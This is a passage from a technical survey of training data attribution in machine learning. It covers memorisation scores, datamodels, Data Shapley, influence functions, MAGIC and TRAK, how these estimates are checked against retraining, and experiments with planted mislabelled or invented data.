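where the probabilities are over the randomness in training. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "lorry". If 95% of networks trained with the photograph call it a lorry and only 5% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.90. An ordinary photograph of a lorry scores close to zero, because networks can infer its label from the others. Replacing the training example with a test example in both probabilities gives an influence score, the effect of the training example on accuracy at the test example.

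Measuring these scores directly to within about 0.1 takes around 100 training runs per example, or five million runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. They could reuse the same networks for every example, so 2,000 were enough for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs.

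About 32% of the ImageNet examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6. The researchers also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training example substantially raised accuracy on a particular test example. The pairs included 1,462 test examples, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training example. In most pairs, the two examples looked alike. These results support Feldman's theory that networks need to memorise rare examples because similar ones may turn up later.

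Besides reducing computation, the shortcut changes what the score measures, which is now the average effect of removing an example from a random 70% of the data instead of from all of it. For the line, C gets a credit of +1.59 when we average over datasets of two points, but +1.29 when we remove it from the full data, because C has more influence on the fit when there are fewer other points.

The same approach works when there is no simple right or wrong answer. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) uses the difference in loss for models that add handwritten digits, with 100 models each trained on 80% of the data. Examples containing the digit 9, which was rare in training, had a mean score of 2.41 and a maximum of 80.38.

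### Predicting the outcome for any subset

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) set out to predict what a network would output after training on any chosen part of the data. A datamodel is a formula for one test input:

predicted output = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over the training points i in the subset

The researchers fitted the weights to the outputs of 300,000 networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each output was the correct label's score minus the highest score for any other label, so it includes a contrast between outcomes. A penalty on the weights pushed most of them to zero, since few training images should matter to any one test image.

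A weight in a datamodel describes the training procedure, not any single network. It also depends on the subsets used to fit it. The three-point dataset has only eight subsets, including the empty one, which we take to predict 0. Fitting the formula to all eight without a penalty gives weights of +2.12 for C, +0.43 for A and +0.22 for B. Based on C's weight, removing C from the full data should lower the prediction by 2.12, but it falls by 1.29. The weight is larger because it is an average that includes the subsets where C has little or no competition.

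The main choice is the fraction of the data in each subset. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a test image of a plane against a blue sky. If each subset contains most of the data, it will always include plenty of similar photographs, so the network gets the test image right even when some are missing, and no single photograph receives much weight. Small subsets sometimes lack the whole group, so each of its members receives some weight. In one case, a datamodel fitted to 10% subsets identified near-duplicates of the test image that one fitted to 50% subsets did not. Large subsets work better for an unusual image that depends on two or three training images, because small subsets rarely include them.

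The fraction is therefore part of the definition. Ilyas and colleagues also proved that Feldman and Zhang's influence scores, if computed from enough networks trained on random halves of the data, are a rescaled version of datamodel weights fitted without the penalty.

### Dividing the credit fairly

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) begin *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* with the question "How much is my data worth?" They had in mind sharing profits among the people who supply data and setting compensation after a data breach. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed an answer called Data Shapley. It applies the Shapley value, which SHAP uses for features, to training points:

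φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S and i) − V(S)] / (number of subsets the size of S)

V(S) is the performance, usually the accuracy, of a model trained on the subset S, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out point i. The division gives every subset size the same total weight. Feldman and Zhang describe their score for random halves as closely related to the Shapley value, but the two weight subsets differently. Nearly all subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it, whereas the Shapley value gives subsets of ten points as much total weight as subsets of half the data.

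To apply the formula to the line, let V be the prediction at x = 2, with V = 0 for an empty dataset. The table shows how much A adds to V in each situation.

| Points already present | Prediction before | Prediction after adding A | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | +2.000 | 1/3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| C | 4 | 3.800 | −0.200 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 3.385 | 3.286 | −0.099 | 1/3 |

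The weighted totals are +0.60 for A, +0.39 for B and +2.29 for C, which add up to the full prediction of 3.29. A and B now have positive credit, although removing either of them from the full data raises the prediction.

The change of sign comes entirely from the empty dataset. If a model trained on no data predicted 2 instead of 0, the credits would be −0.07 for A, −0.27 for B and +1.63 for C. Someone has to choose this starting value, just as they would choose a baseline input for integrated gradients.

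Ghorbani and Zou justify Data Shapley by three fairness conditions. A point that never changes performance gets no credit, two points that always contribute equally get the same credit, and the credit for a sum of performance scores is the sum of the credits for each score. Leave-one-out credit meets all three conditions, although Ghorbani and Zou write that it fails them. It fails a fourth condition from Shapley's original theorem, that the shares must add up to the total being divided. This condition matters a great deal for dividing a payment but much less for explaining a prediction, because an effect generally can't be divided into shares among its causes.

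Calculating exact Shapley values requires training a model on every subset of the data, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate them by adding points in many random orders, stopping each time further points hardly change performance. They applied this method to the UK Biobank, a large medical database with records from 22 centres. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, perhaps because its patients with cancer were not noticeably older than those without it, whereas at other centres they were. These values depend on the algorithm, the performance measure and the other data, as Ghorbani and Zou stress, so Nottingham's records could be useful to another project.

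A Shapley value also may not show how much removing data would change performance. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three clients supply data for a task with three equally important parts. In one case, each client covers a different part. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both cover the same two parts and client 3 covers the last. Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But removing client 1 lowers performance by a third in the first case and has no effect in the second, because client 2 has the same data.

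Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over all possible performance functions, no rule based only on Shapley values can compare two datasets more reliably than guessing. They extend this result to leave-one-out scores. However, Shapley values identify the best subset when the data are a mixture of good and bad points and replacing a bad point with a good one never makes the model worse. This helps explain why Shapley values are useful for finding wrong labels.

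### Training the finished model further

All these definitions require training new models, or at least having records of how training went. Many people can't retrain the model and have no such records, because they downloaded a finished model. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three situations: some researchers can rerun the training algorithm, some have parameters saved during training, and some have only the final model and the training data.

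In the last case, they argue, nobody can go back and measure how much a point contributed. It is still possible to measure how sensitive the model is to the point, by training it further with and without the point:

sensitivity = average of [f(further training without z) − f(further training on all the data)]

Subtracting the second term matters because most networks have not fully converged, so further training changes them even if no point is removed. The average is over random choices such as the order of the data.

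For the line, further training on all three points changes nothing, because the slope already minimises the loss. Training on A and B alone moves the slope towards 1. With a step size of 0.05, the prediction at x = 2 changes by −0.32 after one step, −0.56 after two and −1.21 after ten. Training to convergence changes it by −1.29, the same as retraining from scratch, because the loss has only one minimum. A neural network's parameters may stay close to where they were, and Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training to do.

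A prediction can have zero sensitivity to a training point that contributed to it. Suppose a network fits every training example exactly, including the cat labelled "lorry". Further training without that photograph does not change the network, so the sensitivity is zero. But the network would probably not have called the cat a lorry if the photograph had been missing from the start.

Wei and colleagues used further training to judge existing estimates. Their models were a CIFAR-10 classifier, a version of BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and networks trained on four tabular datasets. For each of 50 or 100 training points per dataset, they trained the finished model further without that point, using 100 random seeds. They then compared the resulting effects with the estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two are proportional.

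First-order methods, which compare gradients without using the Hessian, often had the highest similarity at first, but it fell as further training continued. Influence functions computed by conjugate gradients or LiSSA had a steadier similarity, which sometimes rose but never reached the early peak of the first-order methods. All the estimates did much worse on images and text than on tabular data. Averaging the further training over more seeds raised the similarity, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 seeds.

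The decline is expected because a gradient describes the first step exactly but not how the slope of the loss will change afterwards. For the line, one step of further training without A, B or C changes the prediction by +0.06, +0.26 and −0.32, exactly in proportion to the products of the gradients. After training to the end, the similarity falls to 0.95. The low peak of the influence functions is more surprising, because the Hessian should help. Wei and colleagues think that gradient-based methods are better understood as estimates of further training than of retraining, but on images and text the match is too weak to show that they estimate either one well. Their standard also differs from the proximal Bregman response, the target that penalizes moving away from the current predictions and that researchers designed to be close to influence functions.

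### Choosing a definition

Each row of the next table gives correct credits for the same three points and the same prediction. For further training, the credit is the negative of the sensitivity.

| What happens to the point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from the full data, trained to the end | −0.10 | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| Removed from the full data, three steps, mean of two seeds | −0.07 | −0.32 | +1.25 |
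| Removed from random datasets of two points | −0.10 | −0.31 | +1.59 |
| Weight in a datamodel fitted to all eight subsets | +0.43 | +0.22 | +2.12 |
| Shapley value, empty dataset predicts 0 | +0.60 | +0.39 | +2.29 |
| Left out of one further training step | −0.06 | −0.26 | +0.32 |

C comes first in every row, but the rows differ on whether A and B raised the prediction and on which of the two mattered more.

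A developer deciding whether to drop a record before the next training run should average the record's effect over seeds, because the next run will probably involve different random choices. If the developer is considering many changes to the data, a datamodel is more useful, provided the subsets used to fit it resemble the datasets under consideration. If the product must behave the same way after every update, the change in variance across seeds may matter more than the change in the mean.

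An auditor usually wants to know why one particular model made a certain decision. The kind of removal that best fits this question is repeating the same training run without the record, which requires the developer's code, data and random choices. An auditor without them can only train the model further and measure how sensitive the decision is to the record, and should not report low sensitivity as proof that the record had no effect.

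The right measure for data owners depends on what they want to know. Owners who want a share of the profits need a rule whose shares add up to the total, and the Shapley value is a reasonable choice. Those worried about privacy can ask for the memorisation score of their record. Those who want to know whether the company's model would have been worse without their data need the leave-one-out credit, which will be close to zero for almost everyone in a large dataset.

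No definition is right for all these people. But if the question is what would have happened without a point, removal from the actual dataset is the best definition, with the seed fixed if the question is about one model and the results averaged over seeds if it is about the training procedure. The Shapley value is unique only among rules for dividing a total, and it averages mostly over datasets that nobody used. It credits the owner of A with raising a prediction that would have been higher without A.

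## Experiments that retrain the model to check the estimates

Researchers can check an estimate of how removing certain training points would change a model's output by retraining the model without those points and comparing the actual change with the estimate. Doing this for many points, or many sets of points, gives a list of estimates and a list of actual changes.

Researchers usually compare the lists by their correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated numbers. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line, while the rank (Spearman) correlation uses only the order of the numbers in each list. Neither changes if all the estimates are too small by the same factor. For the line through A, B and C, the influence function's estimates at x = 2 have a rank correlation of 1 with the exact effects and an ordinary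 correlation of 0.99, even though the estimate for C is far too small.

### The first checks

Koh and Liang started with a case that suits the formula, a logistic regression model with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 MNIST digits. They picked a test image the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. LiSSA was also accurate, even though it used only 50,000 randomly drawn images, too few to cover the training set.

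They then tried models that don't meet the assumptions. For the support vector machine, the correlation over the 100 most influential training points was 0.95 after they smoothed the bend in its loss, and still 0.91 with much heavier smoothing. Their hardest case was a convolutional network (a type of image classifier) with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. It had still not converged after 500,000 steps, and they had to add damping. The correlation was 0.86, again for the 100 most influential points.

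This last test was easier than it sounds. For each removed image, Koh and Liang resumed training from the finished network for 30,000 steps instead of training a new one. They therefore measured how an existing network adjusts to losing an image, not what a network that never saw the image would have learned. They also tested only the images with the largest estimated influence, where a real effect is easiest to distinguish from noise.

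### Fragile estimates

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this success extends. They began with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough for them to calculate the exact Hessian. When they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the retraining results, compared with 0.51 without the penalty. Widening the network's layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate.

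For larger networks, they took the 40 most influential training images for a test image and, like Koh and Liang, resumed training without each one in turn. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, with the deepest networks at the bottom.

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
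| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | | |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay made the estimates more accurate on MNIST but less accurate for two of the networks on CIFAR-10, so it is not a dependable remedy. Accuracy also depended on the choice of test image and training images. For a test image with a middling loss, the correlation for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.36 to 0.09. In the small network, the estimates were much less accurate for training images with low influence than for the 100 most influential.

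On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both of the test images that Basu and colleagues tried, but the check itself may have been unreliable. When they trained the network for two more passes with every photograph included, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Extra training alone can therefore hide the effect of removing a single photograph, so they suggested removing groups of photographs instead.

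In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of the fragility in these experiments by examining the metrics and validation procedures as well as the formula. Noise probably explains part of it, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues found good agreement once they averaged over enough seeds, though another team had already proposed a different explanation.

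### The proximal Bregman response

According to Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, the estimates are accurate but answer a different question from the one researchers thought they were asking. They divided the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula describes a shift from the finished model.
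- **Damping.** The added λ holds the parameters near their current values.
- **Early stopping.** If training had not converged, retraining for longer changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing point.
- **Straight-line approximation.** The formula extends the effect of a tiny change in weight to full removal. The leverage error for C is of this kind.
- **Approximate solution.** LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

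Suppose training in the three-point example stops early, at a slope of 1.5, where the prediction at x = 2 is 3.000. Training to the end without A raises the prediction to 3.385, an increase of 0.385. Training to the end with A would have raised it to 3.286, so only 0.099 of the increase comes from removing A.

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts of the mismatch in networks for regression, images and text, deleting a random training example in each of 20 repetitions. The starting point, damping and early stopping caused most of it. For most networks, the straight-line approximation and the approximate solution each contributed at least ten times less. In the three-point line example, by contrast, the straight-line approximation is the only source of error.

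They then defined a quantity that leaves out the three large parts, the proximal Bregman response function. Let θ̂ now stand for the parameters at the end of training, whether or not training converged. The response to removing a point z is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ̂)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here f(xᵢ, θ) is the model's output for training input xᵢ. D is the Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus the value there of the tangent to the loss at the current output, so it is zero when the output doesn't change. For half the squared error, D is half the squared gap between the new and current outputs. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to their current values. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third is the damping penalty.

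For the line that stopped at 1.5, removing A without damping gives a slope of 1.538 and raises the prediction by 0.077. This is close to the 0.099 that the removal contributes and far from the 0.385 that retraining alone would give. For the fully trained line, the response without damping equals the exact removal effect, but with damping of λ = 1, the response to removing C is −0.80 instead of −1.286.

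The next table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and each of three targets for networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Training resumed | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

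With 20 deleted examples, a correlation of up to about 0.44 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the first column is consistent with no agreement, but the last column is not. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are not inherently fragile, and that researchers can judge them using the new quantity instead of retraining. Other researchers adopted the idea. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes its own estimates in these terms, and so does *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting models.

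The reply defends the calculation by giving it a well-defined target, which researchers can use to improve LiSSA or EK-FAC. Bae and colleagues showed that the target itself is useful for finding mislabelled examples. Their point about early stopping is also reasonable, because someone asking about the effect of a missing example doesn't want the effect of extra training included.

Koh and Liang asked what a model would predict if it had never been trained on a given point. The proximal Bregman response instead measures how a model already trained on the point would change if it had to do worse on that point while keeping its other outputs about the same. By design, it excludes the possibility that the network might have developed quite differently without the point. An auditor could report it as a measure of how the finished model depends on the point, but not as an estimate of what would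 have happened without it. Two of the researchers, Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse, still went on to test later methods against retraining.

### Scoring predictions for random subsets

Most of those later tests use the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues proposed in *TRAK* (2023). The score measures how well an attribution method predicts the outcome of training on other datasets. They proposed it because they were dissatisfied with the usual ways of judging attributions. Looking at the top-ranked images is subjective, measuring the exact effects of single points takes too much computation, and success at a side task such as finding wrong labels may depend on the details of that task.

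The method first assigns every training point a score for a given test example. The researchers then draw equal-sized random subsets of the training data and add up the scores of the points in each one. This sum is the method's prediction for that subset. They train models on each subset with different random seeds, average the models' outputs on the test example, and calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and these averages. The final score is the mean correlation over many test examples.

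In this invented example, a method gives four training photographs the scores P = 5, Q = 2, R = 1 and S = −1 for the label "fish".

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 7 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| P and S | 4 | 2 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Q and R | 3 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 |
| R and S | 0 | 4 | 0.3 | 4 |

Two neighbouring subsets are in the wrong order, which gives a score of 0.8. The sums are much larger than the outputs, but the score depends only on the order.

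Removing many training points at once produces larger changes than removing one, and larger changes are easier to measure. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models are enough for a stable score. The same set of models can be used to test every method on every test example.

### TRAK, SOURCE and MAGIC

Datamodels do well on this test, as expected, because researchers fit them to the outputs of models trained on random subsets. But they need tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models. TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the score, needs only a handful. It treats a trained network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients. This turns the problem into logistic regression, where a single Newton step is accurate. TRAK also shrinks the gradients by random projection and averages over several networks. On CIFAR-10 and a language task,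 it could match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time. Influence functions and methods that compare gradients scored far lower.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* presents SOURCE, a compromise between influence functions and unrolled differentiation. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each, so it needs six saved copies of the model instead of a record of every step. In tests that retrained the model up to 100 times on each of 100 random subsets of the training data, SOURCE predicted the outcomes better than earlier methods. Its advantage was greatest for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages.

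*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoided these approximations. It works backwards from the prediction through every training step, adding up how much each training point's weight contributed at each step. This single pass gives the exact derivative of the prediction with respect to the weight of every training point. Because the result is still a derivative, the method estimates the effect of removing a point by extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight, as an influence function does.

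They retrained each model many times, leaving out a different random 1% of the training data each time. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

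Part of this difference comes from the test setup. Ilyas and Engstrom used the same starting parameters and data order in every run, whereas TRAK predicts the average outcome over seeds and so misses effects specific to those choices. Keeping them fixed is appropriate for studying one model, but researchers could average MAGIC's estimates over several runs with different seeds to study the training procedure.

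MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each prediction it explains. Each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor. This is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single prediction, but those methods can explain thousands of predictions with little more computation than they need for one. MAGIC also requires a training run that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard runs don't. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't account for the data used in those steps.

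### The best scores of 2026

Another team has since reproduced the result. In *Bergson*, a free software library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 50 test passages and 400 retrained models. TrackStar, the only method in the table not yet described, is an influence function with compressed gradients, designed for very large datasets.

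| Method | What it uses from training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved copies of the model | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The more of the training run a method takes into account, the better it predicts. The large drop from MAGIC to SOURCE suggests that the details of individual steps strongly affect how a particular run turns out.

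Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, reported the highest scores in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, MAGIC scored 0.995 with 1% of the passages removed and 0.996 with 5% removed. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding scores were 0.91 and 0.78. The language model's response to missing data may have been so much easier to predict because the model started from fixed pretrained parameters, while the image network started from random ones. The tests with Gemma-2B and GPT-2 also covered only fine-tuning, but language models see most of their data during pretraining.

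Chen and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for many predictions. A backward pass takes about as much computation for a weighted sum of predictions as for a single one, so they ran a limited number of passes on well-chosen sums and estimated the scores for each prediction from the results. With 100 passes for 500 predictions, the score was 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the stories, about half of what MAGIC reached with 500 passes. A variant that aimed to recover the influence values themselves scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10, even though its error was only 16%. This can happen because predictions with large influence values dominate the error but count no more than the others in the score.

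Scores from studies with different designs are not comparable. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, report 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, well above the 0.257 that Quirke and colleagues found. But they averaged the estimates over ten models and the outcomes over five seeds. They also measured how much of the variation between retrained models is due to chance. For CIFAR-10, with half the data in each subset, the variance from the seed was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of subset. If λ is this ratio and R is the number of seeds per subset, noise reduces the measured correlation to

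true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

A method that predicted the average outcome perfectly would therefore score only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds, and 0.48 with one. On the two language tasks, where λ was 0.19 and 0.39, it would score above 0.96 with five seeds. A low score on CIFAR-10 may reflect too few retrainings as well as a poor method.

### Removing groups of points

People often want to know how a whole group of training examples, such as all the records from one hospital, affects a prediction. Most methods add up the scores of the group's members. For the line, the estimates for A and B add up to +0.459, and their exact individual effects add up to +0.613. Removing both leaves only C and raises the prediction by 0.714. B has more influence once A is gone, and adding up separate effects misses this increase.

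Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang studied this problem in 2019 for models such as logistic regression. Across many kinds of groups and several real datasets, the predicted effects correlated well with the actual ones, even when the predicted sizes were far off. They also showed mathematically that this correlation is not guaranteed and depends on properties of the data. An engineer could use such estimates to decide which hospital's records to examine first, but not to state how much the records changed a prediction.

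In neural networks, the estimates get worse as the group of removed examples grows. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the data, and the same error makes MAGIC less accurate as the removed share approaches 20%. MAGIC is nearly perfect for small removals, so Ilyas and Engstrom argue that methods that add up scores for individual examples have little room left to improve. Larger groups need a method that allows for interactions between examples.

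Another test is to retrain the model without the training data that a method itself selects. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model mostly on text related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find the words and word fragments that contributed most to its performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This shows that MAGIC found text that mattered, but not that it estimated the size of the effect correctly.

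### Checking an attribution with little computation

Someone who receives an attribution from a company, such as a data owner or a regulator, may be unable to retrain a model hundreds of times to check it. Vary and colleagues reduce the number of retrainings needed. They train models on each subset with at least two seeds, estimate the noise from the differences between the resulting models, and subtract it. With two seeds per subset, they reproduced standard five-seed scores with two to five times fewer retrainings.

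They also corrected a bias that the rank correlation has when the number of subsets is small. With the correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score on CIFAR-10 as 96 had without it, and 4 subsets came within about 3% of the score from 300. However, they had 40 retrained networks for each subset and averaged over 2,000 test images. The regulator can use this kind of check to learn whether the company's method works in general, but not whether its explanation of one decision is right.

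If the company has a reason to cheat, it should hand over its scores before the regulator chooses the subsets. Otherwise it could adjust the scores to fit them. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, formalizes this as a protocol between a party with plenty of computing power and a checker with little. The number of models that the checker must retrain depends on the accuracy it wants, not on the size of the dataset, much as the size of an opinion poll need not grow with the population. The checker must measure the errors of the company's scores and also do something harder, which is to find out whether other scores would have predicted much better. Large errors don't by themselves show that the company's scores are bad, because some outcomes don't closely follow any sum of scores.

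Researchers who can't retrain even a few models have only indirect evidence of whether the estimates are right. One indirect test uses invented facts, which a model can only have learned from the documents that state them, and checks whether a method finds those documents. Quirke and colleagues supply a set of such facts, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also uses invented facts to test methods. A method can find the right documents but fail to predict what retraining would do, or the reverse.

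### Accurate predictions that miss the cause

Agreement with retraining is good evidence about a method's scores as a whole. Chen and colleagues show that if outcomes are sums of individual effects, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual outcomes over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of individual points. A method that scores 0.96 therefore gets most of the effects about right. The few points with large effects influence this correlation most, so the method may still be wrong about thousands of points with small effects.

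The score is less informative when training points can replace one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the model has trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4, and otherwise 0. The groups play identical roles, so a fair method gives all four the same score and predicts the same output for any two of them. But the output is actually 1 after training on groups 1 and 3 and 0 after training on groups 1 and 2.

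A high score also doesn't make an attribution useful for every purpose. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* warns that better predictions of retraining may not lead to better results on tasks such as finding wrong labels. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by how useful it is for decisions about pretraining data, and notes that the examples with the most influence in the past need not be the best to train on next. It argues that attribution adds an understanding of why certain examples helped.

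Tests on random subsets also rarely detect overdetermination, where several training examples are each enough to produce the same prediction. Suppose any one of ten nearly identical photographs is enough for the label "fish". A random half of the data leaves out all ten about once in 1,000 draws, and removing a random 1% of a large dataset almost never removes them all. A method that gives each of the ten photographs a score of zero would therefore predict the output of nearly every retrained model correctly, and an engineer who trusted the method because of this accuracy would wrongly conclude that the photographs had nothing to do with the label.

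## Experiments where the cause was planted in the training data

Researchers don't know in advance which training examples led to an ordinary prediction, but they can plant a possible cause. If they add ten nearly identical photographs labelled "fish" to a dataset, they know those photographs could have taught a model that label, even if removing any one of them changes nothing. They can then check whether an attribution method ranks those ten above the rest of the data.

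The researchers also have to show that the model's behaviour comes from the planted examples. They can train a second model without them, or plant invented facts, which have no other source. They then score a method by its recall, the share of the planted examples that it finds, and its precision, the share of its top-ranked examples that were planted. If 50 documents state an invented fact and a method puts 40 of them in its top 50, recall and precision are both 0.8. Such a test needs only one or two training runs, whereas checking estimates against retraining can take hundreds.

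### Four children in a hospital dataset

In their hospital readmission study, Koh and Liang planted the cause by deleting records. The data covered 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals, with 127 features each, and the model was a logistic regression. Of the 24 children under ten, three had returned to hospital within 30 days. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, which raised the share of children who had returned from one in eight to three in four.

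They then randomly picked one test child that the model had misjudged and calculated every training patient's influence on the mistake. Each of the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. Their influence was also in the right direction, since the three who had returned to hospital pushed the model towards the mistake and the one who had not returned pushed it away.

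The model's coefficients were much less help. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, and 14 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child. A coefficient measures the strength of a feature's effect but doesn't show how many records it is based on, so a coefficient based on four children can look the same as one based on thousands of adults.

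Reading coefficients is a weak baseline, though. Anyone who noticed that the model kept misjudging children could have counted the children in the training data. Deleting the 20 records also caused the mistakes as much as the four that remained, but no attribution method can rank records that are missing from the training data. An engineer who responded to the ranking by removing the four remaining records would leave the model with no data on children, when it needs more.

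### Flipped labels in a spam filter

For a second test, Koh and Liang used 4,147 emails from the Enron collection to train a logistic regression model that recognised spam by its words. Before training, they flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails. They simulated a person who checks the emails one by one and corrects every flipped label. If the emails are checked in a good order, this person can repair the data after reading only a small share of them.

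They ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss. This estimates how much worse the model would do on an email if it had not trained on it, so the score is high when the other emails suggest a different label. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels sooner, and restored the model's accuracy after fewer checks, than checking them at random or starting with the highest training loss. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flipped labels, and the share found hardly varied.

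The three-point line shows why training loss alone may mislead. Suppose C's label should be 3, which would put all three points on one line, but someone typed 6 by mistake.

| Point | Training loss (half the squared error) | Estimated rise in the point's own loss if removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.207 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.827 | 0.472 |
| C | 0.574 | 0.738 |

Someone who checks the points in order of training loss, highest first, starts with B, whose label is correct. C pulls the line towards itself, which reduces its own error. The influence score accounts for this pull and ranks C first.

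### Altered training images

Finding a planted example shows that a method can rank examples. Koh and Liang's attack on their dog-and-fish classifier is more direct evidence that the effects are causal, because altering a single training image was enough to change the prediction for more than half of the test images.

The researchers tested the formula under favourable conditions, because they retrained only the top layer of the network, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. They also chose the altered images for their effect, so the result shows that a single training image can determine a prediction, but not that this usually happens.

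### Invented facts in a controlled corpus

In tests on language models, the planted cause is often a fact. Researchers have disagreed about whether influence functions are better at finding the documents a model learned a fact from than BM25, a search-engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Their benchmarks used different documents, questions and tasks, so nobody could tell why the results conflicted. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, from October 2026, keeps the training procedure fixed and varies one property of the corpus at a time.

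The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on two kinds of fictitious knowledge. In one task, the documents taught the model that an invented function always returns a certain value. In the other, the documents taught it arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues, such as choosing a vehicle's queue by whether it has stalled. The test questions used wording that appeared in none of the documents.

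The researchers varied the number of facts, the number of differently worded documents that stated each fact, and whether the corpus contained distractors. A distractor has the same format as a test question but concerns a function absent from the test questions. Only the function task included distractors. The researchers trained three models with different seeds on each version of the corpus.

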